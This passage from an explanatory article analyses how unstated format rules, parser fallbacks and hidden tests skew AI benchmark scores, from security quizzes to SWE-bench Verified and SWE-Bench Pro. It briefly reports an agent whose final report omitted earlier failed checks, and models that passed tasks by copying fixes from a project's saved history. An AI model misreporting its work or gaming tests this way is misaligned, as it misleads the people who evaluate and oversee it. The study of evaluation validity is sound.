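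In other cases the content clearly matters. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared security guidance chosen for each task with guidance about randomly chosen weaknesses. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote safe C++ code 94.4% of the time with the matched guidance and 14.1% with the random guidance. In Java the gap was smaller, 95.8% against 66.9%. These gaps show that security texts of similar length don't all work equally well, but they don't measure the benefit over no guidance, because irrelevant guidance may itself do harm.

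A paired run on a missing rule is therefore more convincing if a third version of the prompt adds a similar amount of text without the rule. In the parts-cost task, the wrong conventions served as this control. Without it, the experimenter knows the addition raised the score but can't be sure the rule was responsible.

### When knowing the requirements hardly helps

*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a case at the other end of the range. The benchmark gives an agent 100 coding tasks and a simulated user who adds requirements during the work. For example, a student might ask for an explanation of the repair, and a shop owner who can't install software needs the result in a usable form. To pass, the agent must complete the original task and meet all the user's mandatory requirements.

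GPT-6 Luna was run on the benchmark in its normal form, then with all the extra requirements in the first message, and then without those requirements at all.

| Extra requirements | Original task completed | User's requirements met | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed during the work | 24% | 50% | 19% |
| All in the first message | 26% | 51% | 20% |
| Removed | 45% | not applicable | 45% |

Putting the requirements in the first message helped the agent complete only one more task in 100, while removing them helped it complete 26 more. The agent seems to have failed mainly because it struggled to do what the user wanted, even when it knew the requirements from the start, rather than because it learned them too late.

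The difference between 19% and 20% measures the value of learning requirements early, which is narrower than the effect of withholding a rule altogether. In the normal version, the simulated user reveals requirements as the agent progresses and gives feedback on those it hasn't met, so the agent usually learns much of what it needs before the final check. Each version was also run only once, so the comparison could miss a modest benefit or harm.

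Much of the 26-point gain came from completing more of the original coding work. The completion rate was 24% with the extra requirements and 45% without them. Of the 24 tasks completed, 19 also passed overall, so relatively few points were lost at that second step. The extra requirements apparently interfered with the coding itself, much as stating a rule lowered solve rates in *SWE-Gate*.

The 26-point gap probably overstates how difficult the requirements themselves are. Removing the requirements also removed approval steps and the judges that decided whether the agent could proceed. *PersonaCodeBench* also screened for tasks that the same model, GPT-6 Luna, solved in their original form but failed once the user's demands were added, which would tend to widen the gap for that model.

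Some of the recorded failures show why earlier notice might not help. One agent had to deliver a change and show that the user could reverse it. It reversed the change as a test and finished without restoring it, so it had no change to deliver. Another fixed a bug and explained the cause correctly, but its final report left out earlier checks that had failed. These requirements call for careful record-keeping over a long session, and an agent can read them in the first message and still lose track later.

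### What separates large effects from small ones

The formula from the previous section helps to explain the range. Suppose an unstated rule affects a share p of the tasks. On those tasks, the model has a solve rate S, and its compliance rate rises from C₀ to C₁ when the prompt states the rule. If the solve rate stays the same, the gain in the benchmark score is

gain = p × S × (C₁ − C₀).

Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks and a rule chooses between two equally sensible options. If the rule affects every task and stating it raises compliance from 50% to 100%, the score rises by 40 points (1 × 0.8 × 0.5). If the same rule affects one task in ten, the gain is only 4 points. If the rule affects every task but the model already complies 90% of the time by following ordinary convention, stating it can add at most 8 points. If the rule is hard to follow and compliance rises only from 50% to 60%,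 the gain is also 8 points.

Telling the model a rule therefore has a large effect when the rule is arbitrary, applies to every task and is easy to obey once known. The private conventions were designed to be arbitrary and to apply to every task, and the model obeyed them perfectly on eight of the 15 tasks once it had the document. Security is less arbitrary, so Claude Opus 4.5 often wrote secure code without a reminder, and there was less to gain from adding one. The requirements in *PersonaCodeBench* were hard to satisfy even when the model was told them in full.

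The model also has to be able to do the underlying task. Instructions about answer format meet the other conditions particularly well. But in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), stating the required syntax and format raised success from 14.3% to 71.4% on the easiest tasks and only from 4.8% to 23.8% on the hardest.

The formula assumes that the addition doesn't change the solve rate, which was nearly true of the general security sentence but less so of the list of weaknesses. When the solve rate changes, the gain has to be calculated by comparing the two joint pass rates directly. A small overall gain can also hide a large problem on a few tasks. In the example above, the rule added only 4 points to the benchmark score but 40 on the tasks it affected, so the results of a paired run should include a separate score for those tasks.

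## Unstated rules about the form of an answer

A rule about the form of an answer usually applies to every question in a benchmark, so omitting one line from the prompt can change the whole score. Any step in the scoring can introduce such a rule. A parser, usually a few lines of pattern-matching code, searches the model's response for an answer in an expected place. If the parser finds none, a fallback handles the response. A comparison then checks whether the extracted answer matches the stored one.

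Suppose the stored answer is 12.5 kg and a model ends its working with "so the crate weighs 12,500 grams". A parser that requires a number after the word "Answer" finds nothing. A fallback then takes the last number in the response, 12,500, and the comparison, which doesn't convert units, rejects it. A teacher would have marked the answer right. If the prompt had included an instruction to finish with "Answer:" and the weight in kilograms, the model would probably have passed.

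### What the model writes

A prompt must at least make clear that an answer is expected. Mellum2 scored near zero on the question-answering parts of RULER because the prompts did not make this clear, and the model wrote more questions instead of answering (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026, *Mellum 2 Technical Report*). At that stage, the model had not yet gone through its main training in following instructions and had mostly learned to continue a text in the same style.

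The team could have raised the score by adding questions in RULER's style to the training data, but chose not to because that would have optimised for the benchmark rather than the ability it is meant to measure. This was probably right, since training on the format would have hidden the fault in only one model, while a clearer prompt (or a worked example, for a model at this stage) could fix it for others too. Kojic and colleagues used their RULER scores to rank their training recipes and warned readers not to take the absolute numbers at face value. Their appendix supports the diagnosis with a description of the responses but doesn't report a rerun with a corrected prompt. Still, the normal scores on the rest of RULER make a general weakness with long texts unlikely.

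A prompt also has to make clear how many answers to give. SecEval, a multiple-choice benchmark on computer security, tells models to "select the correct answers", but the wording of some questions suggests that only one option is right. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* counted how often models chose a single option on the 927 questions that have several correct ones. The eight models with readable output did so on 10.1% to 33.0% of these questions. SecEval gives credit only for the exact set of correct options, so choosing one of two correct options scores zero, the same as choosing a wrong one. Some models may have chosen one option because they judged the others wrong, and the count can't distinguish them from models misled by the wording. Ending each such question with "one or more options may be correct; choose all that apply" would remove the ambiguity.

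On SECURE, another security benchmark, the prompt template caused problems for one of ten models. Primus-Merged answered multiple-choice questions with explanations, and the parser took the first option letter it found as the answer. An explanation that began by ruling out option B would be scored as answering B. Primus-Merged scored 48 points below its peers, which the auditors attribute to the template rather than the difficulty of the questions. Because this figure compares different models rather than one model under two prompts, some of the gap could reflect a real difference in knowledge. The gaps were larger on CyberMetric, where the four models affected by the literal placeholder in the template trailed their peers by a median of 81.3 points and by as much as 90.9.

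Sometimes the harness cuts off the response before the answer appears, and then no wording of the prompt would help. SecEval allows five tokens per response, but the service that the auditors used for GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% only because the parser took letters from the error messages as answers and a few happened to be correct. With a limit of 16, it scored 81.4%. Models that reason at length before answering run into the same problem. Verma gave one such model 256 tokens per mathematics problem, and on average it used all of them on reasoning. If brevity is part of the test, the prompt should state the limit so that the model can plan for it.

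### Where the parser searches

Verma's experiment on answer extraction, in which identical outputs received very different scores, compared three rules for finding the final number in a solution.

| Rule for finding the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Last number anywhere in the response | 90.37% |
| Number after a marker of four hash signs | 87.87% |
| Number after phrases such as "final answer", or after a closing equals sign | 54.59% |

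The last-number rule credited 33 more answers than the marker rule, partly because some responses continued past the marker. The third rule accepted the widest range of wording but credited the fewest answers, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

For the score to be fair, the prompt has to specify where the answer goes and show its exact form, including the punctuation if the parser depends on it. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, ran the released scorers of eight multiple-choice benchmarks with images on stored responses from five open models. The parser for one of them, ScienceQA, accepts only the sentence "The answer is X." with the letter bare. Llama-3.2-11B mostly put the letter in brackets. The parser failed on 507 of its responses, 460 of which contained the bracketed version. Accepting both forms raised the model's score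 from 44.8% to 74.3% on the same responses. Unless a prompt gives that sentence exactly and includes an instruction to copy it, nothing in a science quiz indicates that brackets matter.

The parser also has to look for the answer where the prompt told the model to put it. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek experiment, taking the last option in the response instead created a 29.8-point artefact. It happened to favour the model they had trained, so they had a reason to believe the result. The artefact disappeared once the scorer read the requested line first.

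CTI-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the cybersecurity audit, has a milder version of this mismatch. Its prompt asks for the final line to contain a code describing a vulnerability's severity, but its parser takes the last such code anywhere in the response. The two rules gave different results on 30.4% of the responses in which at least one of them yielded a code. For Primus-Merged, the figure was 96.5%.

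Treating the last option mentioned as the answer was a mistake in the Greek experiment, but it can be right. MMAD, a benchmark about spotting defects in industrial parts, comes with thirteen harnesses, of which eleven keep the last option letter in a response and two keep the first. Hasan and Lwowski tried both methods on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model that repeats the list of options in its reasoning. It scored 78.4% with the last letter and 68.9% with the first. The last letter matched the model's stated answer in all 1,666 responses they checked. This model gives its answer after its explanation, whereas the penalised Greek responses gave the answer first. Asking for a separate answer line works in both cases, provided that the parser reads that line.

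### When the parser finds nothing

When the parser recognises nothing in a response, six of the eight benchmarks in Hasan and Lwowski's audit assign it an answer anyway. Three use the option whose text most resembles the response, two select an option at random, and one defaults to "yes". On an MMAD question about whether a part was defective, one model replied only that the object was a nail. The scorer treated this as "Yes", the option with the closest spelling, and marked it correct.

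This fallback changed the MMAD scores of two models considerably.

| Model | Responses without a readable letter | Score if these are marked wrong | Score with the closest-option fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 29% | 44.4% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37% | 52.2% | 74.1% |

The other three models always gave a clean letter, and their scores didn't change at all.

Adding a rule to the prompt would not have solved this, because MMAD's prompt already ends with an instruction to answer directly with the option's letter. Pixtral-12B did not follow that instruction on 489 of 1,670 questions. The scores are inflated because the scorer gives credit for answers the model did not give.

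Hasan and Lwowski also checked whether marking unreadable responses wrong would be more accurate. Human readers, who couldn't see the correct answers, labelled what the model had said in 110 of them. Only 23% of these responses committed to any option, yet the fallback marked 72% correct. But 17% stated the right answer in words, such as "No.", and a scorer that accepts only letters would reject all of those. MathVision marks every unreadable response wrong, which avoids giving credit for answers the model never gave but can reject correct answers stated in words.

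The closest-option rule can also lower a model's score. PMC-VQA, a benchmark on medical images, applies it even to responses with a readable letter. On 153 of 600 questions, the rule replaced a correct answer from Llama-3.2-11B with a different option. MathVista uses a similar rule but first has a language model extract the answer from the response, which reduced the rule's contribution from 10 points to 0.9.

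A scorer can also exclude responses it can't read. In one CTI-Bench task, models name the type of weakness behind a vulnerability, and the score is the share of readable answers that are correct. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers in 1,000, both correct, and scored 100%. Its score across all 1,000 questions was 0.2%. It scored 70.9% with the auditors' own harness, which uses a language model to extract and judge answers, so neither of the first two scores is a good measure of what Gemma-4 knows.

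If a scorer gives zero for an answer in the wrong form, the prompt should say so, for example with "a response without a letter on its last line will be marked wrong". A random or spelling-based fallback is unfair even if the prompt states it, because the credit has no connection to what the model said.

Hasan and Lwowski tested only open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Stronger models rarely omit a requested letter, so the fallback probably matters less for them. Whether the parser takes the first or last letter can still matter, as it did for the reasoning model, which never triggered the fallback.

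### When an answer counts as a match

After extraction, the comparison applies its own rules. The prompt should state any rule that competent people would reasonably differ on, such as the number of decimal places, the unit, whether a list must be in a particular order, and which of several names to use. Hidden code tests raise the same issue when they require an exact error message.

Cybersecurity companies give the same group of hackers different names. APT28 and Fancy Bear, for example, are one group. For identifying attackers, CTI-Bench has a strict scoring rule and a lenient one that also credits other names and related groups. AthenaBench, a similar benchmark, only marks answers right or wrong. Models' scores on these tasks differed by as much as 70 points depending on the rule. The gap reflects more than naming differences, because a related group is not always the same group. But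 if a scorer accepts only one name, the prompt should specify which naming system to use.

RedSage-Bench, another of the audited benchmarks, reports three measures on the same outputs, with none marked as official. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole response had to match the stored answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. Presumably it gave the right letter and then kept writing. An instruction to "reply with the letter only" would make the stricter measure defensible, but that measure would then test both instruction-following and knowledge of security.

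A better parser can often handle these differences, but some forms are ambiguous. The Greek scorer that misread full stops in large numbers also removed commas, so 3,5 (three and a half in Greek notation) became 35. Following Greek conventions would fix that case. But "3,500" means three thousand five hundred to an English reader and three and a half to a Greek one, and the characters alone don't show which reading is right. A benchmark that accepts answers in both languages needs to state the convention in its prompt.

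### What changed on CORE-Bench

Rounding was one of the faults on CORE-Bench. Anthropic attributes Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on the benchmark to several fixes combined. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton site that publishes CORE-Bench results, has an intermediate score that helps separate the effects of those fixes.

| Harness | Grading | Claude Opus 4.5's score |
|---|---|---|
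| CORE-Agent | Automatic | 42.22% |
| Claude Code | Automatic | 77.78% |
| Claude Code | After human review | 95% |

The first score comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page, which also lists a score of 33.33% for the model with a third, general-purpose harness. The second comes from the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page. The split between automatic and human grading is less well sourced because it comes from the news site Aigazine, but it agrees with the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, which attributes a drastic improvement to the new harness, "especially after fixing a few grading errors via manual scoring". *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the leaderboard's team spent three days validating the result, which an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, had brought to them.

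If those figures are right, about 36 of the 53 points came with the change of harness and about 17 with the change in grading. The leaderboard's percentages all fit a set of 45 tasks. If that is the number, the reviewers changed the result on about eight tasks, some of which may well have involved an unstated rule about rounding. The reviewers changed the marks by hand, which shows how many answers deserved credit but not how the model would have done if the prompt had stated the rule. The new harness may also have given the model different instructions, so the 36 points could include some effect of the prompt.

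### Regrade first, then rerun

Two steps can separate a fault in the scorer from a rule missing from the prompt. The first is to regrade the original outputs with a more lenient parser. The second is to rerun the model with the full format stated in the prompt, using the original scorer. The cybersecurity auditors also distinguish rescoring stored outputs, which exactly isolates the effect of changing the scorer, from generating new ones, which can differ in other ways.

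If the prompt never stated the format, the two results can be read together.

| Lenient regrade | Rerun with the format stated | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises | Score rises | The model had the right answers and didn't know the required form |
| No change | Score rises | The missing rule affected the answers themselves |
| Score rises | No change | The model has the right answers but doesn't follow the format even when told |
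| No change | No change | The model lacks the ability, or the benchmark has some other fault |

RULER would probably fall in the second row, since even the most lenient parser would have found no answers. The single choices on SecEval are similar, because a parser can't add an option the model never selected.

If the prompt stated the format and a lenient regrade still raises the score, someone has to read the responses to find out whether the scorer or the model was at fault. In the Greek experiment, it was the scorer. On MMAD, Pixtral-12B had not written the requested letter, so it was at fault for the format even where it gave the right answer in words.

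The lenient parser needs checking too, since Verma's most permissive rule gave the lowest score of the three. It also must not have access to the correct answer, or it may read that answer into responses that don't give it. Hasan and Lwowski used a language model as the lenient parser, and its labels matched a person's on 127 of 130 MMAD responses. They estimate that the whole procedure takes about one working day per benchmark.

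The instruction added in the rerun should change only the form of the answer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their trained models scored 3.0 points lower than the original on commonsense questions, and all twelve versions they trained did worse. When they repeated 300 of the questions and asked for only a letter, the trained models scored 1.7 points higher than the original. On logic questions, however, the letter-only prompt reduced the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Such a prompt leaves no room for reasoning. Asking the model to reason first and then put the letter on a final line avoids this problem.

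The cybersecurity auditors reran their eight benchmarks with a common harness that standardised the prompts, length limits, answer extraction and scoring as far as each benchmark allowed. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose from 9.5% to 78.3% on SecEval. Because the new harness changed several things at once, these figures show the effect of the whole procedure and can't isolate the effect of any one missing rule.

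### Following a format as an ability

Software built on a language model needs output that a program can read, and a model that answers in rambling prose will break that software even if the answer is correct. One could therefore argue that following a format is itself an ability, and that a benchmark is right to reward it.

But a test can measure the ability to follow a format only if the model was given the format. A model that writes "(B)" when the prompt didn't ask for a bare letter hasn't broken any instruction. Pixtral-12B can fairly be criticized, because MMAD's prompt required it to answer with a letter. In one response, it wrote that it was giving the option's letter but didn't include one. That failure would matter to a developer choosing between models.

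The auditors checked whether any of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks was meant to test format-following, and none was. A low score on one of them therefore looks like ignorance of security, even when the model lost points for putting the answer letter in the wrong place. Hasan and Lwowski recommend publishing the share of responses in which the parser found no answer, along with the score under at least two scoring rules.

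The Greek experiments show that a model can get better at following the answer format without scoring higher. One model, trained from OpenAI's Gpt-OSS-20B, left out the requested answer line on 83.5% of commonsense questions. A small amount of extra training on answer format reduced this to 25.7%, but the score barely changed, from 53.7% to 53.3%. The corrected scorer searched the rest of the response whenever the line was missing, so it had probably been crediting many of the badly formatted answers already. On mathematics, the score rose from 74.6% to 78.6% as the share of responses missing the line fell from 34.9% to 17.2%.

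## Hidden tests in software engineering benchmarks

Software tests run the model's code, so if a test calls a function by a name the model didn't choose, the program stops there, however well the rest of the code works. A more lenient parser can't fix this, as it often can when a quiz answer is right but badly formatted.

### How a repair becomes a task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a public bug report or feature request. A developer later resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change that contained both new code and tests for it. The benchmark uses the project as it stood before that change, with the issue text as the prompt, and keeps the tests for scoring.

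OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the benchmark's two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the developer's version, so they show whether the agent fixed the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass on both versions, so they show whether the agent broke anything else. The agent's code has to pass all of these tests, but the agent doesn't see them.

The developer wrote the tests knowing what the finished code looked like, usually to catch later changes that would break it. The issue was written before anyone had decided how to fix the problem, so it often leaves out details that the tests require.

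In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in 17,861 training tasks built in much the same way. They gave a language model the issue, the tests and the original fix, and let it run trial patches. In 1,233 tasks, the tests generally suited the issue but also required behaviour that it never mentioned. In another 4,028, the tests were too restrictive or checked the wrong thing. The opposite fault, where a plausible but wrong patch passed the tests, was more common and affected 5,351 tasks.

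The missing detail is sometimes a decision that developers made while discussing the pull request. In one SWE-bench task, the person who filed the issue reports that a function in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, ignores its `copy` setting, and asks whether they have missed something. The developers had decided to phase the setting out, though making it work would also have been a reasonable response. The hidden test requires a warning with the developers' exact wording, including the number of the future version that will drop the setting. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible for an agent that saw only the issue.

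### The function name in the pylint task

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a whole solution can fail because of one missing name. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. The issue is that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes programmers add to show what type of value a variable should hold. In the issue's example, a short class has an argument `a` hinted as a string, and the diagram should show `a : String`.

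An agent could add a few lines to the code that draws the diagram, or write a helper function with any sensible name. The pylint developer wrote a helper called `get_annotation` and put it in a file of utilities. The hidden test file starts by importing that function and two others. If Python can't find `get_annotation`, it raises an import error before running any test in the file. The agent's diagram is therefore never checked, though it may be exactly what the user asked for.

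The name `get_annotation` appears nowhere in the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says that some models might happen to create a function with that name, but that the repair doesn't need one. One added sentence would supply the missing requirement: "Put the code that reads a type hint in a function called `get_annotation` in `pylint/pyreverse/utils.py`." An agent would still have to work out how to read the hints and show them in the diagram.

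### Screening by people in 2024

The pylint task had already passed one screening for unfair tasks. In 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team recruited 93 software developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 on either question excluded the task, as did any other major problem.

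The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issue descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, 68.3% failed the screening. OpenAI selected 500 of the roughly 539 that remained, including as many of the harder ones as possible, and published them as SWE-bench Verified.

These percentages are high partly because the strictest of three opinions decided each case. If each developer had flagged the tests in 27% of tasks, independently of the others, at least one of the three would have flagged 61%. Real reviewers tend to agree more often than that, so the typical developer probably flagged somewhat more than 27%. OpenAI acknowledged that the screening was likely overzealous and was willing to lose some good tasks.

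GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set with the best available harness, compared with 16% on the original. The two sets contain different tasks, so part of the increase could be because the new one was easier. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests the screening had removed tasks that were impossible rather than just hard.

### The 138 tasks that o3 kept failing

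By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked every fault the engineers reported.

OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests required particular implementation details, as in the pylint case. In 26 (18.8%), they checked functions or behaviour that the issue didn't cover. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

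A task from the mathematics library SymPy shows how tests can cover work that nobody asked the agent to do. One pull request had resolved three separate issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed value. The benchmark used only one of those issues as the prompt, a report that the function misses the root zero in certain cases. The tests came from the whole pull request, so they covered all three issues. Models often fixed the missing root but failed tests for the other two issues.

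OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, or 82 of 138. That rate doesn't apply to all of SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI chose those tasks after o3, a strong model, kept failing them, and unfair tests are one cause of repeated failure. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. O3 solved those consistently, so their tests can't be impossible to pass, but some may contain unstated checks that o3 happened to meet.

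If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would have been 83.6%, a little above the 80.9% the best model had reached. But some models were passing tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

### Passing from memory

GPT-5.2 solved 31 of those nearly impossible tasks. One came from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Its tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the prompt did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added `edit_only` "around 4.1 or 4.2", noticed that the project was at a development version of 4.1, and concluded that the setting might still be missing. The model appeared to draw on Django's public release notes.

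An unstated check can reward a model for having been trained on the fix or on later versions of the software. Suppose two models can each fix the bug in 80 of 100 tasks, but in 20 of those 80 the tests require a name that no one could guess. A model that has memorized the names scores 80%, and one that hasn't scores 60%. The 20-point gap reflects differences in their training data. If the prompts included the names, both would score 80%.

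A model that remembers the whole fix may also not need to diagnose the bug, and stating the name would not remove that advantage. It would only stop the benchmark from failing models that fixed the bug without having seen the original fix.

To find out how much models remembered of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the original fix and could vary its approach over 15 turns. For the cases that looked strongest, a judging model then checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the task description and the fix from little more than the task's identifier.

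These conversations show what the models could recall under persistent questioning, but not how often they used such memories in ordinary attempts. The `edit_only` case is therefore more informative, though it is only one task.

An independent experiment suggests that such exposure is widespread. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts split each SWE-bench Verified issue into pieces and revealed them to a model gradually, starting with the broadest. The model had no access to the code or the tests. Every model tested supplied task-specific details it had not yet been shown on more than 65% of tasks. A capable model might infer some of these details from the earlier pieces, but on more than 18% of tasks the models also recalled content from the fix or the tests, which would be harder to infer.

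OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark designed to address both memorised fixes and details missing from the task descriptions.

### Prompts that include what the tests expect

Scale AI built *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) from 1,865 larger software changes, of which 731 are public. The average reference solution has 107.4 lines of code across 4.1 files. To make memorised fixes less likely, the researchers took the public tasks from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same licence. They hoped that AI developers would leave such code out of their training data. They bought other tasks from startups and kept those private.

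The screening for SWE-bench Verified removed vague issues. For SWE-Bench Pro, people instead added the missing information, which Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* presents as closer to how developers work. Each SWE-Bench Pro prompt has a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where the tests call new code directly, an interface section naming the functions and classes they use. If a test checks for a particular error message, the requirements are supposed to quote it.

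In one task, the agent has to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, the Internet Archive's online book catalogue. The problem statement explains why the catalogue needs another source. The requirements specify the exact name of the list that must include the new source, the web address for requesting book data, and what to do if a search returns several books. No agent could have guessed all of that from the problem statement. Under the same system, the pylint prompt would have named `get_annotation`.

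Deng and colleagues tested the effect of the added sections by running two models without them.

| Model | Full prompt | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Removing the requirements and interface lowered each model's score by about two thirds. It also reduced GPT-5's lead from 3.2 points to 0.2. Leaving out the rule in SWE-Gate similarly narrowed the best model's lead.

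Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the tests, which accept only a narrow range of solutions and so reject valid ones when the agent isn't told the expected names and behaviour. This is probably a large part of the explanation, but the requirements also specify which files to change and how to handle awkward cases, so removing them makes the task itself harder. The scores don't show how many of the lost points came from working code that the tests rejected.

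The result also means that scores on the benchmark depend unusually heavily on the people who wrote its prompts. If a model can lose two thirds of its score when the prompts omit all the requirements, one forgotten requirement can easily decide whether it passes a task.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026

The best models' scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited all 731 public tasks and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter checked each task's prompt, its tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. Two reviews of the flagged tasks followed.

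In one review, agents based on OpenAI's coding tool Codex examined the project files and ran the tests. They could therefore check whether nearby code settled a detail that the prompt left out. They repeated this several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five software engineers judged each flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the automatic analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

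OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Because the filter covered every task, the estimate applies to a whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% from February. It may be slightly low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

- overly strict tests, which require details of implementation that the prompt doesn't give;
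- underspecified prompts, which leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a reader couldn't reasonably infer;
- low-coverage tests, which let incomplete solutions pass;
- misleading prompts, which point the agent toward the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The first two are new names for the categories OpenAI used in February. It called tests of unmentioned behaviour "wide tests" then, and called the same fault an "underspecified prompt" in July.

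A prompt and its hidden test can differ by as little as one space. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task whose prompt called for one space while the hidden test expected two. An agent that followed the prompt would fail the test even if it got everything else right.

This prompt contains a wrong rule, not a missing one, so the fix is to correct it. In one respect this is worse than an omission, because an agent given no rule about spacing might produce two spaces by chance, but an agent that follows this prompt is certain to fail. An agent that remembered the original Open Library code and ignored the prompt would pass.

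Models can pass some broken tasks. A model that passes 80.3% of 731 tasks fails about 144, but the agent review judged 200 broken, so the model must have passed at least 56 of those. Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, but the agent review found that fault in only about 30 tasks. By the human figures, the model passed at least 105 broken tasks, and low-coverage tests affected about 69. In the remaining cases, the model must have guessed the missing detail, remembered it or found it somewhere.

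The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents in June, because some models had copied the solution from the project's saved history. Copying a fix gives a model every name and message the prompt left out, so it hides gaps in the prompt even more than memorization does.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It had a commercial reason to dislike the benchmark, since Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points there and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in the same ranking. But SWE-Bench Pro's maintainers later did their own review and found faults in more tasks than OpenAI had.

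### Why the faults survived

Scale AI's staff had checked that the reference solution passed the tests on repeated runs. This shows that the tests run reliably, but not that they are fair, because the details they enforce came from that solution. Finding an overspecified test requires a different working solution, which the builders of a new benchmark usually don't have.

People also checked whether each test was relevant to the task description and not too broad. A test can pass both checks and still depend on an exact message. The requirement writers worked from the original change and its tests, and someone who already knows the answer can easily overlook a detail that a newcomer would need. The changes are large, so each task has many such details to record. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that the tests might reject correct solutions.

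The faults were also harder to notice when agents were weak. If an agent fails three quarters of the tasks because it can't do the work, a few hundred unfair failures don't stand out. As agents improve, the tests reject more working solutions, and these unfair failures make up a larger share of the remaining failures. OpenAI also says better models have made it practical to inspect prompts and tests in such detail.

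### The makers' own review

Scale AI published a revised benchmark on 22 September 2026. According to *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), it has 642 tasks and is now the default version, and the old one remains available for reproducing earlier scores. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) explain how they revised the benchmark. Jeff Da co-led both this paper and the original.

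They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), far above OpenAI's estimate. However, about half of the 480 had faults only in the grading software or its setup. In 141 tasks, or 19% of the original benchmark, the tests had requirements that the prompt didn't state. In another 15, the prompt contradicted the tests.

Most of these omissions were hard to find. The team repaired 119 of the 141 tasks and removed the others. Only 25 of the 119 repairs came from the reviews in which language models searched for faults and engineers judged each report. The other 94 came from a final pass over the whole set before release. Most were short additions, such as an exact value, a piece of text or the order of a list.

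One repair involved vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses. The agent had to make it list the applications installed on a Mac. A hidden test supplied an application in a folder called Sample.app, with a name the program could not read, and expected the program to report "Sample". The original prompt told the agent to preserve names exactly, apart from extra spaces, so agents reported "Sample.app" or an error message, and none solved the task. The revised prompt tells the agent to use the folder name without the ".app" ending, and all five systems tried with it passed the same test.

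Adding requirements to a prompt can also reveal too much. Dan and colleagues found 22 tasks in which the prompt gave away part of the solution or the tests. One prompt specified which block of code to edit in a particular function. The revised prompt described only the error that a user of the function should see. The team removed tasks whose tests depended on how the developer had happened to write the code, because stating the requirement in the prompt would have revealed the solution.

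Scores on the revised benchmark are much higher. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested resolves 87.2%. Comparing these scores with the old ones doesn't isolate the effect of the missing requirements, because the team also removed 89 tasks, repaired the grading software and blocked agents from looking up fixes online. Dan and colleagues add that the projects and their fixes are older than the models, so some of the success may still come from memory.

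Liu and colleagues ran the same models on both versions while testing a method for training coding agents.

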